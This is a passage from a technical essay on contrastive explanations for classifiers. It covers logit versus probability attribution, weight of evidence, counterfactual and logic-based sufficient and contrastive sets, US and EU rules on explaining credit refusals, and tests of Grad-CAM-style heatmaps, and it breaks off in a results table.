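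Even an unmodified GPT-2 has a large offset common to all its logits. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports a raw logit of around −100 for the predicted token. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score among the input tokens in shares that add up to it, so here it was mostly dividing up the offset. The total was negative on 99.5 percent of examples, which inverted the heatmap. The paper therefore subtracts the average logit of the whole vocabulary, or uses a logit difference where there is a natural foil.

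### Explaining a probability

An obvious remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit, and doing so brings in the rivals automatically. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the calculation. Let $c$ be the winning class. Its probability responds to the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c}=p_c(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j}=-p_c\,p_j\quad (j\neq c)$$

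Raising the winner's own logit helps it, and raising a rival's logit hurts it in proportion to that rival's probability. A small change in a feature $x$ can affect every logit at once, so we add up the effects:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c(1-p_c)\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-p_c\sum_{j\neq c}p_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}$$

The rivals' probabilities sum to $1-p_c$. Dividing each by that total gives weights $\alpha_j=p_j/(1-p_c)$, which sum to one, and the expression becomes

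$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_{j\neq c}\alpha_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right]$$

The bracket contains the winner's logit gradient minus an average of the rivals' gradients, weighted by their probabilities, so anything added equally to all the logits cancels out. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM, that a heatmap of the probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the winner's logit heatmap and each rival's.

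In the husky example, "wolf" gets 99.6 percent of the weight and "flute" gets the rest. The bracket is about 0.02 for the ears, −0.99 for the snow and 2.00 for the eyes, which almost exactly matches the husky-minus-wolf column. No one has to specify "wolf" as the foil, because the weights come from the model's own probabilities.

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare this weighting with two others, one that uses only the strongest rival and one that weights all rivals equally. Equal weights give the ears 2.0, the eyes 1.75 and the snow 0. The ears come first again, because "flute", with a probability of 0.1 percent, counts as much as "wolf". Shifts don't affect any of the three weightings, so shift invariance is a reason to compare outputs but doesn't determine which comparison to make.

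Explaining probabilities has costs too. When the model is nearly certain, the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. One solution is to use the log-odds, the logarithm of the winner's probability divided by the probability of everything else:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=z_c-\log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of this quantity is the bracket above, without the shrinking factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this case for tracing a language model's outputs to its training documents, where the usual loss can weaken the signal from tokens the model predicts confidently.

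The separate effects of features on a probability also don't sum to their combined effect. Removing the ears lowers the probability of "husky" by 4 percentage points, removing the eyes lowers it by 46, and removing the snow raises it by 15, a net fall of about 36 points. Removing all three together leaves every label at one third, a fall of about 40 points. *IG-Lens* (2026) addresses this problem for the layers of a language model, where existing methods can divide logits exactly among the layers but not probabilities. It follows the gradient through the softmax in small steps, so that the layers' contributions sum to the total change in probability.

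### Why two-class models seem not to need a foil

With only two classes, the softmax reduces to

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

which is the sigmoid function of the logit difference. A two-class model can therefore compute that difference directly as a single score. If our classifier knew only "husky" and "wolf", its one score could be 0 for the ears, −1.0 for the snow and +2.0 for the eyes. An ordinary attribution of this score would be contrastive, although "wolf" would appear nowhere in it. Wang and Wang proved that training by gradient descent leads to the same weights whether a linear model learns one score or the difference between two.

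*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) studies models that add up one curve per feature, which doctors can read directly. In a two-class model of death from pneumonia, a rising curve for age means a rising risk of death, which may be one reason why explaining a single score seems natural. With three classes, a rising curve no longer guarantees a rising probability. The paper shows six small models that make identical predictions. In all six, the probability of class A always rises with the feature, while the probabilities of B and C always fall. Yet all three curves rise in one of the models, and all three fall in another.

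The same paper also shows how contrast can mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on nearly four million US births to predict survival or one of 11 categories of cause of death. The usual display compares each cause with survival, and in it the curves for all 11 fell as birthweight rose towards 3 kilograms. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. The researchers then shifted the curves so that each followed the average trend in its own class's probability. The new curves showed a lower risk of accidental death for the smallest babies, where the original ones had suggested a higher risk. Arbitrary shifts in the class scores affect neither display, but the first shows risk relative to survival, and this fixed foil misled an expert who wanted to know about overall risk.

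The shift argument doesn't apply to systems that can give one picture several labels, with a separate sigmoid for each. Adding 10 to every score in such a system would make nearly every label almost certain. Each score already compares a label with its own absence. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) uses sigmoid scores to draw heatmaps but still uses a softmax to choose the label. This removes the arbitrary shift, but a heatmap of the sigmoid score for "husky" still may not show why the softmax ranked "husky" above "wolf".

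### Weight of evidence

The method that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose makes the comparison explicit and keeps the contributions additive. It uses weight of evidence, an idea that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and that I. J. Good later popularised. For a hypothesis $h$, an alternative $h'$ and evidence $e$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

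The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive if the evidence is more likely under $h$ than under $h'$, and negative if it is less likely. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, however common flu is. The first term on the right reflects how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence, and most attribution methods mix this in with the evidence.

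For a softmax classifier, the left-hand side equals the logit difference. In the husky example it is 1.0, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for "husky" over "wolf". The weights of several pieces of evidence add up if we calculate each one given the pieces before it. If the two labels are equally common and the features are independent of one another within each label, the husky-minus-wolf column can be read as a list of weights of evidence. The eyes' 2.0 then means that blue eyes are about 7.4 times as common in husky pictures as in wolf pictures.

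A classifier doesn't normally contain these likelihoods, though, and many different sets of them would produce the same predictions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions and calculate the weights from the second model. The explanation is then only as faithful as that model. In their accuracy test, both models were built on the assumption that features are independent within each class, so the test measured the error from limited data but not from a wrong assumption. They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to images, whose likelihoods are difficult to estimate. The order of the features can also change the weights.

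They require an explanation to rule out every alternative because a cough alone doesn't explain a diagnosis of pneumonia when other diseases also cause coughs. Their method rules out classes in groups. For the husky, the first step might compare "husky or wolf" with "flute", where most of the evidence would come from the ears, and the second might compare "husky" with "wolf", where most would come from the eyes. Because the method is designed to discard about half the remaining classes at each step, 1,000 labels would take about 10 steps, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens about 18.

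The arithmetic supports this demand only in part. The classifier outputs "husky" if that class scores higher than the runner-up, "wolf", so comparing the two is enough to establish the result. Deleting "flute" from the classifier would raise the probability of "husky" only from 73.0 to 73.1 percent. But someone who compared only "husky" and "wolf" would conclude that the ears played no part, even though the probability of "flute" would rise to almost 6 percent without them.

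### What a single logit can explain

Defenders of single-logit explanations can reply that the shifted classifier is a different network. Snow contributes 1.0 to the husky logit in the original and 11.0 in the shifted version, which anyone with the weights can check. Two networks can make the same decisions by different computations, and an explanation of the mechanism should distinguish them. On this view, logit attribution has the advantage that its results differ between the two.

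Shifts common to all the logits cancel in the softmax, but there is evidence that they carry information. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that these shifts reflect an image's contrast and sharpness, even though training does not reward the network for encoding those properties this way.

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret logits by treating $e^{z_i}$ as proportional to the probability of the image occurring with label $i$. Under this interpretation, the husky logit indicates how typical the picture is of husky pictures, and adding 10 times snow to every logit treats snowy pictures as far more common, whatever they show. In their experiments, a network's logit gradients became more structured and more explanatory when training brought this implicit model of images closer to the real distribution, and less so when training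 moved it further away.

A heatmap of the husky logit can therefore be a good way to show which parts of the picture the network detects as husky-like, and it can help someone find the dog. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that several families of methods locate objects better when they explain logits. Wang and Wang agree on this point and recommend choosing between logits and probabilities case by case.

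This defence works for questions about a class's score but not about the classifier's choice. Wang and Wang found that altering an image to raise a class's logit does not reliably make the classifier more likely to choose that class, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) confirmed this in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for language models, states that it attributes logits and leaves the attribution of probabilities to future work. Often the choice is less visible. Classifiers built with the software library PyTorch usually output logits, so people apply methods designed for probabilities to logits instead, as Wang and Wang point out. Someone looking at a heatmap marked only "husky" may not know whether it explains the logit or the probability, and in the worked example the snow counts for "husky" in one and against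 it in the other.

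## Counterfactual and logical explanations

An explanation built only from a classifier's decisions avoids the shifts that can distort a heatmap of one logit. Researchers build such explanations either by searching for a changed input that receives a different output or by proving which features of the actual input are enough to guarantee its output.

### The nearest input with a different result

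*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have approved one if she had earned £45,000. She learns what she could check, dispute or change, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

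To find such a statement, let $f$ be the trained model, $x$ the applicant's data, $y'$ the output she would have preferred and $d$ a measure of distance between inputs. The search is for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target output, and the second penalises straying from the real data. The model's weights stay fixed while the input changes. In practice, one solves for $x'$, then increases $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving a person several may be more helpful than only the closest.

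The choice of $d$ determines which counterfactual is closest. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This puts features measured in pounds and years on a comparable scale and tends to leave most features unchanged.

They showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for one black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under ordinary squared distance, the nearest input with an average prediction was a white student with an exam score of 28.9 and an impossible grade-point average of 5.3. Under the recommended distance, it was a white student with the same 3.3 average and an exam score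 of 33.5. Changing the distance shifted the explanation from mainly the student's grades to mainly the exam score, although the prediction and the target stayed the same.

Both answers also change the student's race, which shows that the network's prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual may leave a variable unchanged even when the prediction depends on it. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although race still affected its predictions.

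A counterfactual explanation can omit evidence against the predicted label. In the husky example, "without the blue eyes, the label would have been wolf" is a correct counterfactual, but it doesn't mention the snow, which counted against "husky". Removing the snow would only have increased the lead of "husky" over "wolf", so a search for the smallest change that flips the label leaves the snow in place.

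### When there are more than two classes

If a bank can only grant or refuse a loan, a refusal has only one alternative. With three or more classes, a counterfactual search for any label other than "husky" stops at whichever is easiest to reach, which may not be the one the person had in mind. Setting a particular class as the target solves this problem and gives the counterfactual a named foil.

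A counterfactual still differs from a comparison of the two outputs on the original input. The table of scores in the previous section shows why the model chose "husky" rather than "flute", but no counterfactual does, because "flute" doesn't win in any of the eight combinations of present and absent features. Its best result is a three-way tie when all three features are absent.

For every label, there will normally be some input that a real image classifier gives that label. But the input closest to a picture of a dog that is labelled "flute" may have most of the picture's pixels replaced. Learning that the label would have been "flute" if the picture had shown a flute tells us little about the classification of the dog picture. Lipton's Difference Condition requires a second case to compare with the first. In a counterfactual explanation that second case is invented, and the explanation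 is informative only if the two cases are similar.

### Pertinent negatives

Some counterfactuals add something that was absent. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor may diagnose flu because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum. The three symptoms are pertinent positives, features whose presence is enough for the diagnosis, and the missing chills and sputum are pertinent negatives, features that must be absent for it to hold.

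For a neural network, the method looks for a small addition $\delta$ to the input $x$ that makes the original label $t$ lose. The main part of the quantity it minimises is

$$\max\Big\{z_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x+\delta),\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

which is the original label's lead over its strongest rival. The number $\kappa$ sets how far the rival has to pull ahead before extra evidence stops counting. Other terms keep the addition small and, optionally, realistic. To find pertinent positives, the method instead looks for a small part of the input that gets the same label on its own.

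In one example, the network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. The formula compares two outputs, but nobody has to specify 5 as the foil because the search finds the competing output that takes the least change to reach. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested a network that sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. A medium-risk invoice could have moved in either direction, but high risk was closer, so the method explained why the invoice wasn't high-risk. An employee who wanted to know why it wasn't low-risk would have needed a different explanation.

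Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3 percent of the pertinent positives and 94.7 percent of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6 percent of the positive reasons from LIME and 88.2 percent from LRP, two attribution methods that don't produce pertinent negatives. These ratings show that the reasons looked sensible to people who knew the business, but not that the network used them. The researchers also report that every pertinent negative changed the label and every pertinent positive preserved it, but their method selects them for those effects.

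Pertinent negatives differ from suppressive evidence. The missing chills support the diagnosis of flu, whereas a symptom the patient does have may count against it. Dhurandhar and colleagues deliberately leave out suppressive evidence because they think someone who asks why the network chose a label mostly wants to know what supports it, and that information that weakens the case is secondary. Their explanations are therefore contrastive but include only supporting evidence.

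"Absence" is clear enough for symptoms on a checklist and for digits drawn on a black background, where a black pixel means no ink, but it is much less clear in a photograph. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most prominent pixel value, such as the median or the most common one, as "no signal" and any move away from it as an addition. In a picture of a husky on snow, that value might be white, so a dark patch would count as an addition and the snow that favours "wolf" would count as no signal. Brown eyes are also ambiguous because they can be described as the absence of blue or the presence of brown.

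*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) avoids some of this by treating pertinent negatives as ordinary counterfactuals. It argues that computing the two is equivalent, so methods for finding counterfactuals can also find pertinent negatives. But if the search can replace features as well as add them, its result shows only what would have had to be different, not what was missing from the picture. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful for distinguishing similar classes. A microwave, for example, lacks so many features of an aeroplane that a list of them would be overwhelming.

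### Sets that guarantee a result and sets that can change it

Logical methods replace the search for one nearby input with a statement about all possible inputs. Let $v$ be the actual input, $c$ its class and $\kappa(x)$ the class that the model gives to any input $x$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if every input that agrees with $v$ on those features gets the same class:

$$\forall x:\quad x_S=v_S\;\Rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=c$$

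An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. A contrastive explanation is a set $T$ that can overturn the result if its features change while all the others stay put:

$$\exists x:\quad x_{\bar T}=v_{\bar T}\;\text{ and }\;\kappa(x)\neq c$$

where $\bar T$ means all the features outside $T$. Again, nothing in the set can be superfluous.

Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant has sufficient income and either a good credit history or a guarantor. An applicant has all three. Income and history are enough for the loan even without a guarantor, and income and a guarantor are enough even without a good history, so the abductive sets are {income, history} and {income, guarantor}. The bank would refuse the loan only if the applicant lacked the income, or lacked both the history and the guarantor, so the contrastive sets are {income} and {history, guarantor}.

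Removing one feature at a time would miss part of this. The loan still goes through if only the good history or only the guarantor is removed, so each would seem irrelevant by itself.

Each abductive set is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets, meaning that it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set and no smaller part of it does. For example, {income, history} shares income with {income} and history with {history, guarantor}. Each contrastive set is also a minimal hitting set of the abductive sets. {History, guarantor} shares history with one abductive set and guarantor with the other.

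Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always holds, building on work on fault diagnosis from the 1980s. If a set contains no features from some contrastive set, all the features in that contrastive set are free to change and can overturn the result, so the first set doesn't guarantee it. If the set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, no combination of changes to the remaining features can overturn the result, so the set guarantees it.

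A feature therefore appears in some abductive set exactly when it appears in some contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. We can derive all the explanations of one kind from all those of the other, so the complete answers to "why?" and "why not something else?" organise the same information in two ways.

The duality also has practical uses. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing contrastive sets and deriving the smallest abductive set from them is often faster than searching for that set directly. The derivation is NP-hard and may take very long in the worst case, but modern solvers can often do it. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can compute all the contrastive sets for a decision tree in polynomial time, but not all the abductive ones.

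Ignatiev and colleagues introduce their definition of a contrastive explanation with the question "why this and not that?", but explanations that fit the definition answer "why not anything else?" *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) points out that the definition is easy to adapt to a particular class.

In the loan example, suppose the bank refuses applicants without sufficient income, and refers applicants to a human adviser if they have the income but neither a good history nor a guarantor. The general contrastive sets are still {income} and {history, guarantor}. The answer to "why granted rather than refused?" is {income}, and the answer to "why granted rather than referred?" is {history, guarantor}. The general list contains both sets, but the adaptation also shows which question each one answers.

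### Excluding every rival without naming one

An abductive explanation is the best counterexample to the view that every explanation of a decision needs a named foil, because it gives conditions that guarantee the decision. If income and a good history guarantee the loan, they rule out refusal, referral and any other result the bank might add without changing its rule for granting loans. In a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a set of prompt words that guaranteed the next token would rule out the other 199,999.

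The husky classifier has just one abductive set, {eyes}. Blue eyes put "husky" 2.0 ahead of "wolf". The snow can reduce that lead by only 1.0, and the ears don't affect it. Against "flute", the eyes give a lead of 1.5, which the other features can only increase. So the classifier labels any picture with blue eyes "husky". The ears, which ranked first in support for the husky logit, don't appear in the explanation.

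But this calculation used the scores for "wolf" and "flute", because the husky logit alone could not guarantee that "husky" would win. If blue eyes added 1.5 to the wolf score instead of subtracting 0.5, the husky logit would still be 5.5, but "wolf" would win with 6.5. The finished explanation omits the competing classes because a person or a solver has already checked them all.

Sufficient sets also treat evidence against the result unexpectedly. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) models legal precedent as a classifier whose features favour either the plaintiff or the defendant. In its trade secrets example, the plaintiff wins because the defendant obtained the secret by deception, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders.

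Deception alone doesn't guarantee the same result in a later case. The guarantee also requires that nobody could have reverse-engineered the product, because being able to reverse-engineer it would be a further point for the defendant, which the first court never had to weigh. The two points the defendant did have are not in the sufficient set because the court has already found that deception outweighs them, so the plaintiff would win with or without them.

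In this model, then, a guarantee omits opposing evidence that was present but outweighed, and includes the absence of opposing evidence that might have changed the result. The snow in the husky picture is left out for the same reason. Omitting suppressive evidence is reasonable because the result didn't depend on its presence, but the omission is a real loss for someone who wants to know how close the decision was. Liu and colleagues' example also shows why even an accurate list of supporting features is usually not enough for a guarantee.

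A sufficient set can therefore replace a named foil when the question is whether the result would hold whatever the values of the other features. It doesn't show which feature excluded which rival. In the bank example with three possible results, {income, history} guarantees the result, but an applicant would need the contrast to learn that her income kept her from being refused and her history kept her from being referred.

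### Guarantees for counterfactuals

An ordinary counterfactual guarantees a different result for only one exact input. An applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been enough may reach that income a year later, when several other details in her file have changed and the guarantee no longer applies. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, address this by combining the two kinds of set. Their explanation specifies which features change, what values they change to, and which features must stay the same. All other features may vary freely.

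Suppose our bank refuses someone with insufficient income, a good history and no guarantor. From the new explanation, she would learn that sufficient income will get her the loan as long as her history stays good, with or without a guarantor. To compute this explanation, one first finds a contrastive set and a new input that gives the changed result. One then finds an abductive set for the new input. This set contains all the changed features, and any other features in it must stay fixed. The same procedure works for a named foil.

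The researchers tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets, each with 7 to 60 features. They used ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks, and every computation finished within the five-minute limit.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Median time | 0.5 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Features to change (mean) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
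| Features to keep fixed (mean) | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Features in an ordinary abductive set (mean) | 9.0 | 19.7 |

In the last three rows, two changes were typically enough to alter a network's prediction, but guaranteeing a prediction required about 20 features. A person may well prefer the short contrastive explanation, even though the longer one gives more information.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Lewis evaluate a counterfactual by what happens in all the closest alternative worlds, and Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also tried to compute all the closest alternatives. For the tree ensembles, 428 of the 3,755 searches reached the five-minute limit, and the completed searches each found from 1 to 17,697 closest alternatives.

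Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also ran a software implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method. It found a valid counterfactual for 92 percent of the tree predictions and 89 percent of the network predictions, and changed about 20 features on average, compared with two for the new method. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because the older method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE, a popular counterfactual method, came close to the new method, changing 2.3 and 2.1 features on average, but it lacks the new method's guarantee.

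The networks in these experiments had at most 1,121 trainable weights. Even GPT-2 small has more than 100 million, and the results give no reason to expect that exact proofs will be computationally feasible at that size.

### Guarantees about concepts in images

Reasoning about concepts instead of pixels is one way to keep the problem manageable for larger image models. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest", each represented as a direction in the model's internal activity. They erase concepts from that activity and observe whether the label changes. Here, an abductive set is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when the others are erased, and a contrastive set is a smallest set that changes the label when erased.

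For some correctly labelled pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" was sufficient by itself for the label, and for some pictures of deer, "forest" was. This is useful for checking whether a model recognises backgrounds instead of objects. The researchers also looked for explanations shared by many pictures that the model treated alike. In the four groups they discuss most fully, five or fewer explanations covered every picture, at least with the best-performing way of erasing concepts.

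The searches still required considerable computation. Each was limited to ten hours, and with one of the three erasure methods, none found any abductive sets. Other searches found far too many. One returned an average of more than 10,000 abductive sets per picture for satellite pictures of lakes that a model had misclassified as pasture.

Checking even one abductive set exactly is infeasible, because with 300 concepts and a set of ten there are $2^{290}$ combinations of the other concepts to test. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never removes the label, so a single test with all the other concepts erased is enough.

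In effect, they assume that no concept in the picture counts against the winning label strongly enough to overturn it. They tested this by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another, to sets that had passed the single test. The label stayed the same in 99 percent of checks for lakes mistaken for pasture, but in only 53 percent for rivers mistaken for annual crops. For most groups of pictures, the figure was between 65 and 90 percent.

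These failures matter for explanations that report only the evidence supporting a label. The retained concepts were enough for the label until other concepts from the same picture were restored, as we would expect if some of those concepts favoured a rival label. Part of the effect may come from the method, since erasing one concept can disturb others. Still, a set of concepts that fails in nearly half the checks is not sufficient for the label, and it leaves out the evidence against that label.

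The contrastive sets don't have this weakness. Canizales and colleagues prove that their shortcut identifies those sets correctly even when the assumption is false. One example is enough to show that a change can overturn a label, but a guarantee has to hold for every combination.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States already have to choose a comparison when they explain why they refused someone credit. Regulation B entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons, and its official commentary lets lenders select those reasons from a credit-scoring system in more than one way. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of everyone who applied. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results to either.

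The two comparisons can produce different reasons. Take an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 60:

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Credit history | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 71 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant's main shortcoming is credit history, with a gap of 8 points. Compared with all applicants, it is income, with a gap of 12 points. The main reason depends on the reference group, and naming the foil ("approved") wouldn't settle it, because the score, the decision and the foil are the same in both comparisons.

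Neither comparison is a counterfactual. If the applicant's credit history rose to the average of those who just passed, the total would be 58, and the lender would still refuse. If her income rose to the average of all applicants, the total would be 62, and she would get the credit. A reason that is legitimate under the commentary could therefore be a poor guide for someone who wants to know what to improve.

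European law has moved closer to counterfactuals. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

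The court added that telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. A counterfactual is therefore an acceptable form of explanation, but not a required one. The court also did not specify which data to vary. As in the example of the law students' predicted grades, that choice can determine whether the person is told about her grades or her exam.

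## Tests on image classifiers

Rudin expects heatmaps for different labels to match often, as those for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" do, because heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and a picture has the same edges whichever label is being explained. A classifier that was always wrong could produce the same map for every label, so seeing only the map for the correct label can give people false confidence in both the map and the classifier. Only studies of people can test that effect on trust, but tests on classifiers can show how often the maps match and whether comparing labels helps.

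### Why maps for different labels look alike

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested layer-wise relevance propagation on the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. All three were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each test picture, the researchers drew one map for each of the three highest-scoring labels and a fourth for ten labels together, chosen at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical.

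This happens because the method starts from a label's logit and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. Neurons that were inactive for this picture receive nothing. Where a layer keeps only the largest value in each small region, only the neuron with that value receives anything. The picture alone determines which neurons receive a share, and the label affects only how much each one receives.

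The rule that Gu and colleagues used in all but the first layer also loses suppressive evidence:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $R_j$ is the share that has reached neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ if that weight is positive and zero otherwise. A connection that lowered the activity of neuron $j$ therefore gets no share.

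Their remedy, contrastive relevance propagation, draws a second map for everything except the chosen label and subtracts it from the first. One version spreads the label's score evenly over all the other labels before propagating it back through the network, and another reverses the signs of the label's final weights. On photographs of zebras and elephants together, the ordinary method marked both animals for either label, while both contrastive versions marked only the right one. But the method sets negative values to zero after the subtraction, so the final map omits regions that favoured other labels. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that maps for similar classes still look similar, and those are the classes a network is most likely to confuse.

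A test of the maps covered a small patch at the brightest point with average pixel values and measured how far the label's score fell. On AlexNet, the contrastive versions caused the largest falls. On VGG16, they only narrowly beat ordinary relevance propagation (0.384 and 0.391, against 0.371), and guided backpropagation, an older method, beat them all (0.448), even though its maps hardly depend on the label. That can happen because the test measured only one label's score, so a patch that supported every label equally could do as well as one that distinguished them.

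### Grad-CAM and the values it discards

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), remains one of the most widely used heatmap methods. It uses the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in VGG16, that records where in the picture the network detected a certain pattern.

Grad-CAM computes how the logit of class $c$ would respond to a small change at each position of feature map $A^k$, and averages these gradients over the map's $Z$ positions. The average is the map's weight, $\alpha_k^c$. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together and sets every negative total to zero:

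$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose that in one square of the grid the network detects fur with a strength of 2 and stripes with a strength of 3, and that the weights for "husky" are +0.5 for fur and −0.5 for stripes. The total is −0.5, which Grad-CAM's final step sets to zero, so the square looks the same as a patch of empty sky. If the stripes had a strength of only 1, the total would be +0.5 and the square would be faintly bright, with no sign that the stripes counted against "husky".

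Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values in the final step because they wanted to show only what supported the label. They thought the negative regions probably belonged to other categories in the picture, so this step deliberately removes evidence for competing classes. When they kept the negative values, the error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent.

This is a sensible choice for finding objects, but we can learn little from it about explanation. They also found that replacing each gradient with its absolute value, which counts evidence against a label as evidence for it, lowered the error rate slightly, to 58.19 percent. Because the test rewards this mistake, it cannot show whether opposing evidence matters to the decision. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also defended using only positive gradients in Grad-CAM++, on the grounds that a version with negative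 gradients did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 images.

Grad-CAM can show the evidence against a label in a separate map. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the label. Few people who use the standard map see this second one.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 percent. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 40 percent to about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "boxer" still located the dog, which they present as robustness. The method is robust for finding a dog, but the heatmap didn't reflect the change in the network's decision, since it pointed to the dog both when "boxer" was a plausible answer and when its probability was almost zero.

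### How often the top two maps coincide

Grad-CAM can separate labels whose evidence lies in different places. In a system that answers questions about pictures, its map for "red" highlighted the lower part of a fire hydrant, and its map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. *CASE*, by Williamson and colleagues, tests the harder task of separating two plausible labels for a single object.

For each picture, the researchers drew one map for the network's first choice and one for its second, took the brightest 5 percent of pixels in each map, and measured how many the two sets shared. Two random sets would share about 5 percent. The researchers tested only whether the median overlap was below 50 percent, a much more lenient standard. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for how far each picture's overlap lies above or below that threshold.

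The tests covered five existing methods on four network architectures. All five methods build heatmaps from weighted feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. For each combination of network and dataset, the tests used the images that the network classified correctly out of a sample of 1,000. The results for ImageNet are below. A p-value under 0.05 is a pass, and a value near 1 means the overlap was mostly above half.

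| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
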